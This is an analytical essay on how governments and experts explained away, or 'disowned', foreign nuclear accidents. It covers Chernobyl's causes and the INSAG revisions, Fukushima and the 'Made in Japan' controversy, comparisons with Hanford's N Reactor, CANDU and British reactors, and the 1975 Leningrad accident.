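The test began at 01:23:04, when the staff shut off steam to the turbine. Four of the eight pumps started to slow. For about half a minute the readings stayed within the expected range, and the commission found nothing in them that called for action. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the commission could not establish. The rods started to descend, and three seconds later the power had passed 530 megawatts and alarms were sounding.

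Later calculations suggest that the power rose to several tens of times its starting level in about five seconds, mostly in the lower part of the core. Fuel burst and broke the channels that held it. The pressure lifted the plate and jammed the control rods halfway down. The control engineer's log entry for 01:24 begins "Severe shocks".

### Why the advisory group changed its mind

The group wrote INSAG-1 in the week after the Vienna meeting, largely from what the Soviet delegation had told it. INSAG-1 concluded that the operators' errors and violations were the major factors, and that features of the reactor had amplified them. It also warned that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be correct in every detail.

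When analysts tried to reproduce the accident in late 1986, some found that steam bubbles alone did not easily account for the power surge the Soviet delegation had described. They proposed the control rods as an additional cause, and this proposal apparently came first from the West. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at another conference in Vienna in 1987. Meanwhile the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, the scientific manager of the RBMK project, had compared 13 proposed explanations, including sabotage and a hydrogen explosion, with the plant's recorded data. Only the control-rod explanation was consistent with the data. The institute shared responsibility for the reactor, so it had little reason to favor this result.

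Some Soviet experts suspected the design from the start. On 1 May 1986 V. P. Volkov, who led the institute's research on RBMK safety, wrote to his director that the accident was caused by the design of the core and a poor understanding of its physics. But at two meetings in June, a council chaired by that director attributed the accident to the staff alone.

Several of the violations listed in INSAG-1 also turned out not to be violations. The group had written that the rules forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts, but there was no such rule in 1986. The chief engineer had authorized the staff to disconnect the emergency cooling, and disconnecting it did not affect the accident. INSAG-1 describes a computer printout that should have warned the operators that too few rods were in the core. According to the commission, they never had that result, because analysts calculated it at another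 power station after the accident.

The staff had also disabled an automatic shutdown that would have triggered when the turbine stopped. In 1986 the group wrote that this shutdown "would have saved the reactor". By 1992 it had learned that the plant's procedures required the staff to disable the shutdown at low power. It also thought the shutdown might well have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier, because it would have inserted the same rods into the same core.

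INSAG-7 still faults the operators for letting the number of rods in the core fall below the minimum, and it calls some of their critical actions "most ill judged". Its harshest criticism is that when they could not reach the planned power, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping. But Soviet psychologists who compared the operators with staff at other Soviet plants found nothing unusual enough to have directly caused the accident. In the commission's words, they were neither better nor worse than the others. The comparison does not show how a British or American crew would have behaved, but it does make it hard to blame an exceptionally bad shift.

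Some of the physics is still in dispute. The institute that designed the reactor calculated in 1990 that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel and something else must have contributed. The commission was unconvinced, because small changes in the assumed starting conditions greatly changed the results of such calculations. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer whom the court had sent to a labor camp, complained in Nuclear Engineering International that INSAG-7 repeated an error about the temperature of the cooling water. The institute and Dyatlov both had reputations to defend, but either could still be right.

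The group accepted that nobody might ever know for certain what started the surge, and added that a failed pump or a broken fuel channel could have caused an almost identical accident. Each of these triggers would have worked through the positive void coefficient, so the disagreement about how the accident began does not undermine the claim that the explosion depended on the reactor's design.

### Safety culture

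The advisory group coined the term "safety culture" in its first report on Chernobyl. In a passage on the operators' behavior, it recommended that plants supplement formal procedures with a "nuclear safety culture" and enforce it with "the necessary disciplinary measures". By 1992 the group attributed the accident to a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, among those who designed, built and regulated reactors as well as those who ran them.

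Until 1984 the state committee that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. The commission found that the design broke Soviet safety rules in several ways. The rules required designers to list any violations and get the committee's permission for them, but the safety report for Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors listed none, and the committee approved it. Soviet engineers had discovered the fault in the control rods at another plant in 1983, but nobody had corrected it.

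Differences in safety culture between countries are much harder to check than differences in void coefficient, though. Engineers can measure whether a reactor's power rises when its water boils, but the quality of a country's safety culture is a matter of judgment, and people tend to judge it adequate before an accident and poor after one. Some parts of it are easier to check, such as whether the regulator is independent of the builders. A government that claims a better safety culture needs to name specific differences of this kind before anyone can test the claim.

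### Reactors that shared some of the features

Other reactors besides the RBMK have combined a graphite moderator with water cooling. Nine of them ran at the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State between 1944 and 1987, according to Hans Toffer of the contractor Westinghouse Hanford (in *Evolution of the Hanford Graphite Reactor Technology*). The last was the N Reactor. The European Nuclear Society, an association of nuclear professionals, wrongly claims in an undated fact sheet that no other type of reactor has this combination. Canada's CANDU reactors and Britain's gas-cooled reactors also had something in common with the RBMK.

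| | RBMK | N Reactor | CANDU | British gas-cooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator | Graphite | Graphite | Heavy water | Graphite |
| Coolant | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Heavy water | Carbon dioxide |
| Effect if the coolant boils | Power tends to rise | Power tends to fall | Power tends to rise | Cannot boil |
| Fuel in separate pressure tubes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full containment | No | No | Yes | No |

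The US Department of Energy reviewed the N Reactor at Hanford because it closely resembled the RBMK. Congress also asked its auditors, the General Accounting Office, to compare the two. GAO's *Comparison of DOE's Hanford N-Reactor With the Chernobyl Reactor* (1986) identifies as one of the most significant differences that hotter cooling water tended to reduce power at Hanford and increase it at Chernobyl. The difference arose because the N Reactor had less graphite for each ton of fuel and needed its water to help slow the neutrons, so losing the water weakened the chain reaction.

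Westinghouse Hanford Company's *Chernobyl Lessons Learned Review of N Reactor* (1987) goes further and calls a runaway like Chernobyl's "physically impossible" there. The company ran the site and had an obvious interest in saying so, but its reasons concern physics and hardware that others could check. Besides the negative void coefficient, the N Reactor had two separate shutdown systems that worked in under three seconds, and its control rods had no graphite sections. The company also argued that graphite, the most commonly mentioned resemblance between the two reactors, had not materially contributed to the start of the Chernobyl accident. A reactor can therefore use graphite, as the RBMK did, without having the flaw that led to the accident.

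The N Reactor nevertheless had worrying weaknesses. It had run three years beyond its expected life, and many of its parts were deteriorating. In an accident, its metal fuel could produce more hydrogen, an explosive gas, than the RBMK's oxide fuel. Physics Today (1987) reported that there were no hydrogen monitors around the graphite, although reviewers had recommended them, and that nobody had tested the reactor under conditions in which many tubes had ruptured. The reactor had a confinement, a building that vents steam and filters out radioactive material, instead of a full containment. The operator had never found a credible accident that would defeat the confinement, but GAO noted that after Chernobyl the operator began to analyze accidents it had previously considered not credible.

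Six outside experts who reviewed the N Reactor for the Department of Energy were more critical of it than the department's own staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl-Like Reactor in U.S. to Shut Down*. GAO later reported that two suggested shutting it down and four wanted faster safety upgrades. The panel's chairman, Louis Roddis, wanted it closed permanently unless national security required its plutonium (Los Angeles Times (1986)). The shutdown of January 1987 was supposed to be temporary. The experts' concerns went well beyond a repeat of Chernobyl, so a government that had asked only whether the reactor could run away like an RBMK might have kept it running.

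CANDU reactors are a harder case for anyone who blames the void coefficient alone. They use heavy water, made with a heavier form of hydrogen, as both moderator and coolant, in separate circuits. If the coolant boils, the moderator still slows the neutrons and the power tends to rise. *Power Reactor Safety Comparison*, a paper by Meneley and Muzumdar for the Canadian Nuclear Society, calls this an "undesirable characteristic" and says the design compensates for it with both inherent and engineered features. Most CANDU plants have two independent fast shutdown systems, one that drops rods into the core and one that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid into the moderator. A Canadian official could therefore say that the plants can stop a surge in time, though this defense depends on equipment working when it is needed. He could not say, as a British or American official could, that boiling would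 slow the chain reaction or could not happen.

Meneley and Muzumdar also point out that experts have given less attention to other ways a chain reaction can speed up. In a light-water reactor that makes steam in its core, for example, the chain reaction speeds up if the steam bubbles suddenly collapse.

Britain's graphite reactors were cooled by gas, which cannot boil, so they lacked the RBMK's central defect. In 1968 two Soviet ministries approved a gas-cooled graphite design for Chernobyl too. The following year they switched to the RBMK because its equipment was easier to get, although it had come out worst of the three options on engineering and economic grounds.

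However, Britain had already had a serious accident in a gas-cooled graphite reactor. At Windscale in 1957, staff were heating the graphite of an air-cooled plutonium-production reactor to repair radiation damage. Operator error and faulty instruments allowed the uranium fuel to overheat, and it caught fire after the chain reaction had stopped. Unlike Chernobyl, the accident did not involve steam bubbles or a runaway chain reaction. Later British power stations sealed their carbon dioxide coolant in a closed circuit, so the Windscale accident could not have happened there in the same way.

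### Other ways to wreck a reactor

Even a runaway power surge is not unique to the RBMK. INSAG-1 lists three earlier accidents of this kind, all in experimental reactors of other types. One was at SL-1, a small American light-water reactor that blew up in the early 1960s after an operator pulled a control rod out too far. These reactors were very different from commercial power stations, and the advisory group concluded that designers must make such surges extremely unlikely in any reactor.

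For most Western power reactors, the more likely danger was a loss of cooling. A negative void coefficient helps stop the chain reaction but doesn't remove the heat that the fuel keeps producing. In one respect American light-water reactors were more vulnerable than the N Reactor at Hanford, whose graphite could absorb heat. GAO wrote that a total loss of cooling water could start to melt the fuel in a commercial light-water reactor within 10 to 30 seconds, compared with seven minutes at Hanford.

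Of the reactors compared here, only the RBMK combined a strongly positive void coefficient with shutdown rods that could make a power surge worse. The Chernobyl explosion depended on that combination, so a British or American official could fairly say that it would not happen in the same way at home. To claim that no British or American reactor could have a severe accident, the official would have needed separate evidence about those reactors' cooling, hydrogen, containment and anything else that might fail.

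## How was Fukushima explained as a Japanese failure?

Foreign officials could point to a real engineering difference between the Chernobyl reactor and their own. This was harder after Fukushima, because the plant's light-water reactors were of an American design and Japan had an excellent reputation for engineering. People who wanted to disown the accident talked instead about the size of the tsunami, the age of the plant and, above all, the Japanese companies and officials in charge of it.

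At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's northeast coast. The running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, but their fuel still needed cooling, and the plant soon lost the electricity needed to cool it. Transmission towers collapsed, cutting the outside supply, and the tsunami poured over the seawall and flooded the emergency diesel generators and an underground switchboard, according to *Issues for the Second Independent Accident Investigation* (Suzuki, 2026). The wave was about 15 meters high, and the site stood about 10 meters above the sea. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a wave of about six meters. Three cores melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

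### A wave beyond the design

Some experts denied that the plant had failed. In March 2011 the American Nuclear Society, a professional association, wrote that Fukushima "could actually be considered a 'success'" given the scale of a natural disaster that the designers had not considered. Sir David King, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, told the press that all the nuclear plants hit by the tsunami had "acted as they were meant to, including Fukushima". He called the tsunami "an extremely unlikely event" that had overwhelmed defenses built for much lower floods.

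Downer quotes both of these interpretive defenses and thinks defenses of this type are hard to sustain. He accepts that the wave exceeded the plant's design basis, and that this clears many of the engineers, who could only build to the specifications they received. But somebody chose those specifications, and a design basis is supposed to describe the conditions a plant will meet in its lifetime. Anyone who says the wave exceeded it is therefore admitting that part of the safety assessment was wrong. Downer also doesn't think the event was unimaginable. The earthquake was only the fourth largest in a century, the area lies where three fault lines meet, and experts had repeatedly warned of the danger.

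The Japanese parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission (NAIIC in English, 国会事故調 in Japanese) to investigate the accident. The Japanese digest of its 2012 report contains stronger evidence against the interpretive defense. The commission found that TEPCO and its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had understood since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site would cut off all power. They also knew that a tsunami higher than an engineering society's estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage a core. The agency knew that TEPCO was putting off countermeasures but gave it no clear instruction to act.

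TEPCO and the regulator had already worked out what a wave of that height would do, so it is hard to call the tsunami unforeseeable, although knowing the consequences of such a wave is not quite the same as expecting one. The commission suspected that TEPCO called the tsunami unexpected to avoid responsibility. It also objected that TEPCO had been too quick to blame the tsunami alone, because in 2012 investigators could not yet enter the reactor buildings or rule out that the earthquake had caused a small leak of cooling water in reactor 1.

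The interpretive defense is reassuring for a foreign country only if no hazard there could exceed the local design basis by as much as the tsunami exceeded Fukushima's. An inland plant is safe from tsunamis, but a river or a failed dam might flood it. Downer cites the person who led a 2011 NRC study of flooding, who claimed that the Oconee plant in South Carolina was almost certain to melt down if the dam upstream of it failed. He thought such a failure was hundreds of times more probable than the tsunami that hit Japan. He was in open dispute with the NRC, which he accused of censoring his study, so his estimate shouldn't be treated as settled. Still, an American official who wanted to show that an accident like Fukushima could not happen in South Carolina would have had to address the risk from the dam.

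### An old plant, and some British emails

Much of the early commentary was about the age of the plant. The British columnist George Monbiot, quoted by Downer, called it "a crappy old plant with inadequate safety features". A report for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences said that the plant's reactors lacked the safety improvements of newer designs.

British officials made similar arguments in private. Edwards (2011), in *Revealed*, described more than 80 emails that the government released under freedom of information law. On 13 March, two days after the earthquake, an official at the business department wrote to nuclear companies that the accident was not as bad as it looked on television. "Radiation released has been controlled – the reactor has been protected," the official wrote. Two major explosions at the plant followed. Downer quotes another passage, in which a civil servant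 wanted to show that the events were "all part of the safety processes of this 1960's reactor".

That phrase combines two defenses that do not fit together well. The official had no need to mention the reactor's age if the safety systems were working as intended, and using its age to explain a problem meant admitting that there was one.

The business department official invited the companies to send comments for use in ministers' briefings, so that everyone would be "working from the same material". The official told Areva, the French manufacturer, "We need to quash any stories trying to compare this to Chernobyl." Western officials had spent 25 years explaining that Chernobyl was a Soviet matter, and that explanation would no longer help if the public came to see Fukushima as the same kind of event. Japanese authorities at first rated the accident at level four on the international scale,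 but in April they raised it to seven, the same level as Chernobyl.

The government replied that it had been right to share information with nuclear site operators, and that it had avoided a rush to judgment by asking the chief nuclear inspector, Mike Weightman, for an evidence-based report. A source at the energy department added that the business department official was junior and had no responsibility for nuclear policy. That is a fair point about the most embarrassing emails, but senior people were involved too. The head of the energy department's office for nuclear development asked EDF, the French company that wanted to build new reactors in Britain, to welcome the safety review ministers were about to announce. In April his office invited companies to discuss a joint strategy for maintaining public confidence in nuclear power.

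None of this shows that British reactors were unsafe. But the official who called the reactor "protected" on 13 March could not have known whether that was true, and was already planning what the public should conclude.

In the emails, Westinghouse, which hoped to sell Britain its new AP1000 reactor, also admitted that the design was not meant for earthquakes as large as the Japanese one and would need changes for places like Japan or California. That limit is reasonable for Britain, where nobody expects a magnitude 9 earthquake. But it complicates the argument from age, because the safety of a new reactor, like that of an old one, depends on how well someone has judged the hazards of its site.

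### The same design in America

The argument from the reactors' age was least useful to the United States. According to Downer, Fukushima's reactors were General Electric Mark I models, designed in the United States, where 23 such reactors were still in use. Strictly, "Mark I" refers to the containment around the reactor. Other countries, including Switzerland, Spain and India, had also built Mark I reactors.

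An American official therefore could not say that the United States had no reactors like those at Fukushima. To some extent, he could say that the accident had not depended on the design. The plant lost its cooling because water reached the electrical equipment, and an identical reactor on a hill with dry generators would have kept its cooling. But this argument moves the claimed difference from the reactor to the site, and the official would then have to show that experts had assessed American sites more accurately than they had assessed Fukushima.

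Downer doubts that Japan had assessed the plant's safety much differently from other countries. General Electric helped lead the original approval of the plant, probably using the same assumptions and models it used at home. Regulators in several countries later reassessed the plant's Mark I design with newer methods and again declared it safe, so the age of the original assessment does not fully explain the failure. He concedes that a design could reasonably be considered safe enough for the United States but too dangerous for Japan, which has far more earthquakes. However, the disputes over Japanese earthquake models that came to light after the accident resembled disputes that American experts were still having about their own models.

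He also recalls Japan's reputation before it was treated as an exception. A headline in the Washington Post asked who could build a completely safe reactor if the "technologically brilliant Japanese" could not. Foreign authorities had been saying for decades that Japanese reactors were safe. If Japan's regulators had been so much worse than others, foreign regulators had either failed to notice or kept quiet about it.

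### Rules that the companies helped to write

Much more evidence supported the compliance defense. NAIIC's members and staff interviewed 1,167 people over six months and concluded that the accident was "man-made" and preventable.

They found that in 1993 a government advisory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had decided that plants did not need to plan for a long loss of all alternating-current power, which is what happened at Fukushima in 2011. The commission had asked the power companies themselves to write the justification for this decision.

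In 2006 the regulator told companies to check their plants against new earthquake guidelines. TEPCO promised its final report by June 2009, then moved its internal deadline to January 2016. Both TEPCO and the regulator knew that the plant needed strengthening to meet the guidelines, yet TEPCO had done none of this work on reactors 1 to 3, the ones that melted down. The regulator treated the process as voluntary and allowed the delay.

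NAIIC's explanation was regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. TEPCO knew more about reactors than its regulator did, and the regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. TEPCO also had reason to resist new rules, which it feared would force it to shut down existing reactors and weaken its position in court by undermining its past claims about safety. The regulator feared lawsuits over plants it had already approved. A new safety measure was awkward for both because it implied that the old assessment had been wrong.

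The commission blamed the operators far less than the Soviet court had blamed Chernobyl's. It found that they could do very little once the plant had lost all power. They had no manual for one of reactor 1's emergency cooling systems and too little training on it, and they had to study poor diagrams by flashlight. The commission held TEPCO's management responsible for these problems. It also warned that replacing individuals or renaming the regulator would not prevent another accident.

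James Acton and Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, reached a similar conclusion in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012). They documented organizational errors and wrote that the accident "does not reveal a previously unknown fatal flaw associated with nuclear power". They thought countries could prevent such accidents by periodically reassessing their plants against the best current practice.

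This explanation differs somewhat from the usual compliance defense, in which the rules are sound and somebody breaks them. TEPCO did break rules, and according to press reports that Downer cites, it had covered up breaches for years, including data about cracked pipes. But the most damaging failures in NAIIC's account were legal at the time. No rule required the plant to survive a long blackout, and the companies had helped to keep such a rule from being adopted. Anyone who claims that Fukushima would have been safe if TEPCO had obeyed the rules therefore has to identify an existing rule that would have protected the generators from flooding.

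Downer accepts that misconduct contributed to the accident, but he objects that misconduct is normal. Sociologists have found in many industries that people gradually drift away from the rules, and after Fukushima journalists found evidence of malpractice at nuclear plants around the world. He argues that an assessment that assumes perfect behavior is wrong in the same way as one that gets the frequency of earthquakes wrong. Rules also have gaps and need interpretation, so even people who try to follow them perfectly must sometimes guess.

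His argument matters most when the claimed risk is very small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor melts down once in 100,000 years if its owner acts on warnings and once in 1,000 years if its owner ignores them. If one owner in twenty ignores them, the average across all reactors is about one meltdown in 17,000 years. The careful owners' figure is correct for their own reactors, but applying it to all reactors leaves out more than four-fifths of the total risk.

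### "Made in Japan", but only in English

NAIIC's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan, wrote the best-known sentence about Fukushima. In his message at the front of NAIIC's English summary, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, he called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan". He traced it to "ingrained conventions of Japanese culture", including obedience, reluctance to question authority, "groupism" and insularity. He thought the result might well have been the same if other Japanese people had held the same jobs.

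The passage blaming the accident on Japanese people's reflexive obedience is missing from the Japanese version. In the foreword to the Japanese digest, Kurokawa traced the accident to the years of rapid economic growth, when politicians, officials and business leaders pursued nuclear power together and regulatory capture took hold. He blamed nearly fifty years of one-party rule, along with lifetime employment and promotion by seniority. He also mentioned a "mindset" among Japanese people who took these arrangements for granted. Japanese readers therefore got some of the cultural argument, but in a milder form tied to particular institutions.

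The sentence that foreigners remember best is not in the official report, which is the Japanese version. According to a notice in the English summary, the summary is a "Global edition" for the convenience of foreign readers, and the Japanese version prevails wherever the two differ.

Richard Katz raised the discrepancy on a University of Tokyo discussion forum, in *Telling foreigners Japanese culture caused Fukushima* (Katz, 2012). Okumura (2012) replied that the chairman's message read as though a professional writer who was a native English speaker had composed it almost from scratch. Another contributor, Nitta (2012), checked parts of the full report and found a good analysis of institutions with no cultural determinism. Someone familiar with Kurokawa's thinking had told him that the cultural theory was the chairman's personal opinion and was older than the investigation. That is hearsay,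 but it would explain why the theory is in the foreword and not in the findings that Nitta checked.

Tatsujiro Suzuki, vice chairman of the government's Atomic Energy Commission, complained that the investigators seemed to present themselves one way to the Japanese and another way abroad, according to the Associated Press's *AP Interview*. The American political scientist Gerald Curtis called the appeal to culture "the ultimate cop-out", because if culture explains behavior, nobody has to take responsibility.

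Nobuo Ikeda, the president of a Japanese policy institute, made the criticism that bears most directly on disowning. In *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident “Made in Japan”?* (Ikeda, 2012), he wrote that if the causes lay in the peculiarity of the Japanese people, "other nuclear power plants around the world would be deemed safe". He added that regulatory capture was not a Japanese invention and that even the Japanese term for it came from English. The explanation he rejected would have been convenient for the nuclear industry everywhere except Japan, yet Ikeda did not oppose nuclear power. He thought that official radiation limits were too strict and that the evacuation had done more harm than the radiation.

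Kurokawa stood by what he had written. In a short note on his website, he replied that the two documents were similar in length but different in content, and that the foreign press had also praised the report. He told the Associated Press that he had made similar points in Japanese elsewhere in the report and had wanted to reach a global audience. "This is unique to Japan," he said, "a culture that stresses conformity, where people don't complain." Some Japanese experts agreed. Toshiro Kitamura of the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, an industry body, considered the phrase "made in Japan" apt (Kitamura, in *What is the Background of Fukushima Daiichi Accident?*). He believed the accident involved unique factors with deep roots in Japanese society.

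Kurokawa meant to be hard on his own country, and The Hindu observed that at first glance his message read like an apology to the world. Such an apology also helps foreigners who want to disown an accident. World Nuclear News, the industry's news service, reported the findings under the headline *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* and told readers that the commission had singled out no organization as responsible, "but rather Japanese culture itself". That was wrong even about the English version, in which Kurokawa wrote that the report singled out "numerous individuals and organizations for harsh criticism". Its readers would have missed TEPCO's delays and the regulator's silence, the parts of the report that a foreign regulator could compare with its own conduct.

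"Japanese culture" also fails the three-part test, because nobody can say what would count as not having it. Regulatory capture is easier to test. In a later paper, Kurokawa and Ninomiya described the commission's conclusion as regulatory capture. The Japanese foreword had already said the same.

### Was the captured regulator peculiar to Japan?

Ikeda argued that lobbying was fiercer in the United States, where power companies file many lawsuits against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The lawsuits are weak evidence of regulatory capture and might even be evidence against it, since a company that has captured its regulator has little reason to sue it.

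American officials could have drawn a far better relevance defense from NAIIC's findings than from talk of Japanese obedience. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered every American nuclear plant to keep equipment and train staff for a total loss of power. The Japanese regulator learned of these measures but never passed them on to the companies. The commission thought that if the regulator had passed on the necessary parts and required companies to act, the accident might not have happened. The two countries therefore did differ in a way that may well have determined whether the accident occurred.

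In July 2011 an NRC task force concluded that a sequence of events like Fukushima's was unlikely in the United States and that American plants could keep running. But it also recommended that companies protect the emergency equipment introduced after 2001, which had been meant for a terrorist attack, from floods and earthquakes, and have enough of it to deal with several reactors at once. At a plant in Fukushima Daiichi's position, the water that flooded the generators might have flooded the emergency equipment too, and the staff would have had to cope with several failing reactors together.

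American plants were also less prepared than they appeared on paper. The NRC had developed guidelines for accidents that nobody had planned for, but according to Downer, training in them was voluntary and operators did not have to show that they knew them. A 2011 audit found that plants had largely neglected the guidelines. This looks similar to the Japanese regulator's habit of leaving important safety work to the companies' goodwill, although the Americans at least had guidelines.

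In a similar British case, documents obtained by Edwards showed that the safety regulator had privately agreed with industry representatives on the text of an announcement about Fukushima's effect on new reactors. Tom Burke, a former government environmental adviser, said that British officials were repeating Japan's mistake of being too close to the industry. Agreeing on a press statement is much less serious than letting a company delay strengthening a reactor for seven years, but a regulator that wants to show it is independent of the industry would do better to write its own announcements.

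### The repairs

The European Union said it would reassess all its nuclear plants, and the IAEA announced a five-point plan to strengthen oversight of reactors worldwide. The NRC found that its assessments "do not adequately weigh the risk" of threats to emergency generators, and began to revise how it dealt with floods.

These reviews supported a redemption defense, but Downer is not sure how much they fixed. When the NRC approved two new reactors in Georgia in February 2012, it did not require the owners to adopt any rules that might come from its work on Fukushima. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against the approval for that reason. The vote shows that most commissioners were willing to go ahead before the repairs were finished, but the repairs may still have been made later.

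Downer's deeper objection is that even if experts show they have corrected the errors an accident revealed, they can't show that no others remain. The next accident may have nothing to do with a tsunami. Jet airliners became very reliable because engineers learned from thousands of accidents over billions of flights, and no country would accept nearly that many reactor accidents.

That is true, but running a reactor sensibly requires only an assessment that is good enough for the decision at hand. Raising the generators at a plant that floods is worth doing even if other dangers remain. The objection is to officials who announce such a repair and then go back to quoting a risk of one accident in 100,000 years, as though the rest of the calculation had also been checked.

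### The case against Downer

Fukushima is an awkward example for Downer's argument about events that nobody thought to include, because people had thought of the tsunami. By the commission's account, TEPCO and its regulator knew five years beforehand what a wave higher than the site would do. The technical analysis worked in that respect, but the people who received it did nothing. A critic could fairly call this a management failure and argue that better management could prevent the next accident without anyone solving the problem of unknown dangers.

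Evidence from other plants on the same coast supports the critic. NAIIC's members also inspected Onagawa, Tokai and Fukushima Daini, none of which had a meltdown. Onagawa was closer to the center of the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and was hit by a wave almost as high, but its owner had built it on higher ground. So an adequate design basis for that coast was possible, and Onagawa's owner had chosen one decades earlier. That counts against the interpretive defense, because it shows that a plant could survive a wave of that size. It also counts heavily against Kurokawa's cultural explanation, because Onagawa's owner, like TEPCO, was a Japanese company.

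Onagawa is less helpful to foreign regulators who wanted to keep using their old figures, because the same national regulator had allowed both plants to run. No one could tell from its approval which of the two would survive, and before March 2011 foreign authorities did not warn the public that Japanese approvals were less reliable than their own. Downer's argument is strongest here. An official abroad could truthfully say that Fukushima was preventable, that TEPCO had ignored warnings and that a well-placed plant would have survived, but all of this became widely known only after the accident, when investigators questioned more than a thousand people and demanded documents that TEPCO had not made public.

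Downer's argument shows that a low calculated risk is not enough to reassure the public without evidence that owners act on the warnings they receive. Regulators could supply some of that evidence by publishing the warnings each plant has received about floods, earthquakes and loss of power, with the date of each warning and the date the owner finished the work. For TEPCO, such a list would have shown an earthquake review due in 2009 and still unfinished in March 2011. The argument doesn't show that any particular reactor in France or Ohio was dangerous, or that careful regulation makes no difference.

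## What does it cost to disown a disaster?

A country that wrongly disowns a foreign accident may skip precautions the accident could have taught it, and may keep quoting an accident rate that leaves the accident out. The Soviet Union and Japan are the obvious cases to check for skipped precautions, because both had seen serious accidents abroad before they had their own.

### Three Mile Island, seen from Moscow

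On the morning of 28 March 1979, a fault in the cooling system of reactor 2 at Three Mile Island led to the worst accident in American nuclear power. The reactor was running close to full power and had been open for only three months, according to Bowdoin College's *Chernobyl & Three Mile Island*. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and stuck open, so cooling water kept escaping. A control room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. Another instrument misled them into thinking the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling it. About half of the core melted, though the containment kept in almost all of the radioactive material.

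Engineers call this a loss-of-coolant accident. Something very similar had happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The same kind of valve had stuck open and the operators had also cut back the pumps, but the reactor was at low power and they noticed the open valve in time. Some of the manufacturer's engineers urged it to warn its other customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

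Anatoly Aleksandrov, the physicist who headed both the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the institute that oversaw the RBMK, apparently blamed the Three Mile Island accident on capitalism. In the Sakharov Foundation's *The Myths of Yablokov*, two scientists at Harvard recall that the newspaper Izvestia quoted him as saying it could "only happen in a capitalist country where they put profits ahead of safety". One of them, who was lecturing in the Soviet Union that week, says he told his audiences that no engineer should believe this, and predicted a really bad Soviet accident within a decade unless attitudes changed. They were writing in the 1990s, so the quotation may not be exact, and the prediction should be treated with caution because he reported it after it had come true. But Downer also found Soviet claims that inferior Western safety practices explained Three Mile Island. Western officials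 made the same argument about the Soviet Union after Chernobyl, seven years later.

The technical version came from Boris Semenov, a Soviet engineer who ran the IAEA's department of nuclear energy and safety. Downer paraphrases him as ruling out a meltdown like Three Mile Island's. Semenov's own claim was narrower. He wrote in *Nuclear power in the Soviet Union* in June 1983 that because the RBMK had more than 1,000 individual primary circuits, "a serious loss-of-coolant accident is practically impossible". He didn't mention Three Mile Island in that sentence, but that was a loss-of-coolant accident, so the paraphrase is loose but not unfair. According to a note on its first page, the article gave his personal view.

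His reasoning works for a single broken tube, which would drain only a small part of the core. But the tubes drew their water from shared pumps and pipes. A few weeks before the article appeared, a KGB officer in Moscow wrote a secret memorandum, *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations* (Samoilov, 1983). He warned that if one of the main pipes burst, the coolant could escape in 10 to 25 seconds, and that several older reactors had no system for flooding the core in an emergency. He called the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl stations the most dangerous in the country, because it was practically impossible to build a protective shell around an RBMK.

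The memorandum shows that the kind of accident Semenov told foreigners was impossible was still in dispute at home. But it did not predict the Chernobyl disaster. Samoilov was worried about the kind of accident that Semenov dismissed, and reactor number four at Chernobyl was not on his list of units without emergency flooding. He also claimed, with no calculation to support it, that radioactivity at the site would be 60 times higher than at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

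Soviet engineers may have taken Three Mile Island more seriously than Aleksandrov's remark suggests. Julius Goodman, an émigré physicist who had worked on Soviet reactor safety, told a reporter days after Chernobyl that Three Mile Island had persuaded the Soviet Union to build containments, starting in 1980 (Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Rated Damaged Plant Among Safest*). The timing doesn't quite fit, since the first of the large Soviet pressurized water reactors started up in 1980 with a containment that engineers must have designed before Three Mile Island. If Goodman was right about the motive, the Soviet Union was quietly learning from the accident while disowning it in public, but what it learned did not make the RBMK safer.

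### A burst tube at Leningrad

The Soviet Union had a more useful warning of its own in the 1975 accident at the Leningrad nuclear power plant. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024) reconstruct the accident in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, mostly from the memoirs and comments of people who worked there.

On the night of 30 November 1975, staff at the first RBMK power station were taking one of reactor 1's two turbines out of service for repairs. They had reduced the reactor to half power when an operator disconnected the wrong generator, the one still carrying a full load. The protection systems shut down the turbine and then the reactor. Xenon, which absorbs neutrons, began to build up in the core. The staff could try to bring the reactor back at once or let it stop completely, which would have kept it out of action for a day or more.

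To overcome the xenon and restart the reactor, the operators pulled out nearly all the control rods, leaving fewer than the rules allowed. On the second attempt the chain reaction restarted, but only in one region of the core, and they raised the power there too quickly. Fuel overheated and a tube burst, letting contaminated water into the graphite. A moisture alarm went off, and the senior reactor engineer, Mikhail Karrask, pressed the emergency shutdown button. The plant later had to remove almost a hundred fuel assemblies from that part of the core. Estimates of the radioactivity that escaped range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies.

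Much of this account comes from Viktor Abakumov, another engineer on the shift, who blames Karrask. Karrask thought the shift had saved the country from a catastrophe and complained that it got reprimands instead of medals. The two men agree on enough to make the resemblance to Chernobyl plain. In both cases the staff had a reactor full of xenon and too few rods in the core, and wanted to carry on. The Leningrad staff feared losing their bonuses, and a two-hour stoppage could lose more than a million kilowatt-hours of planned output.

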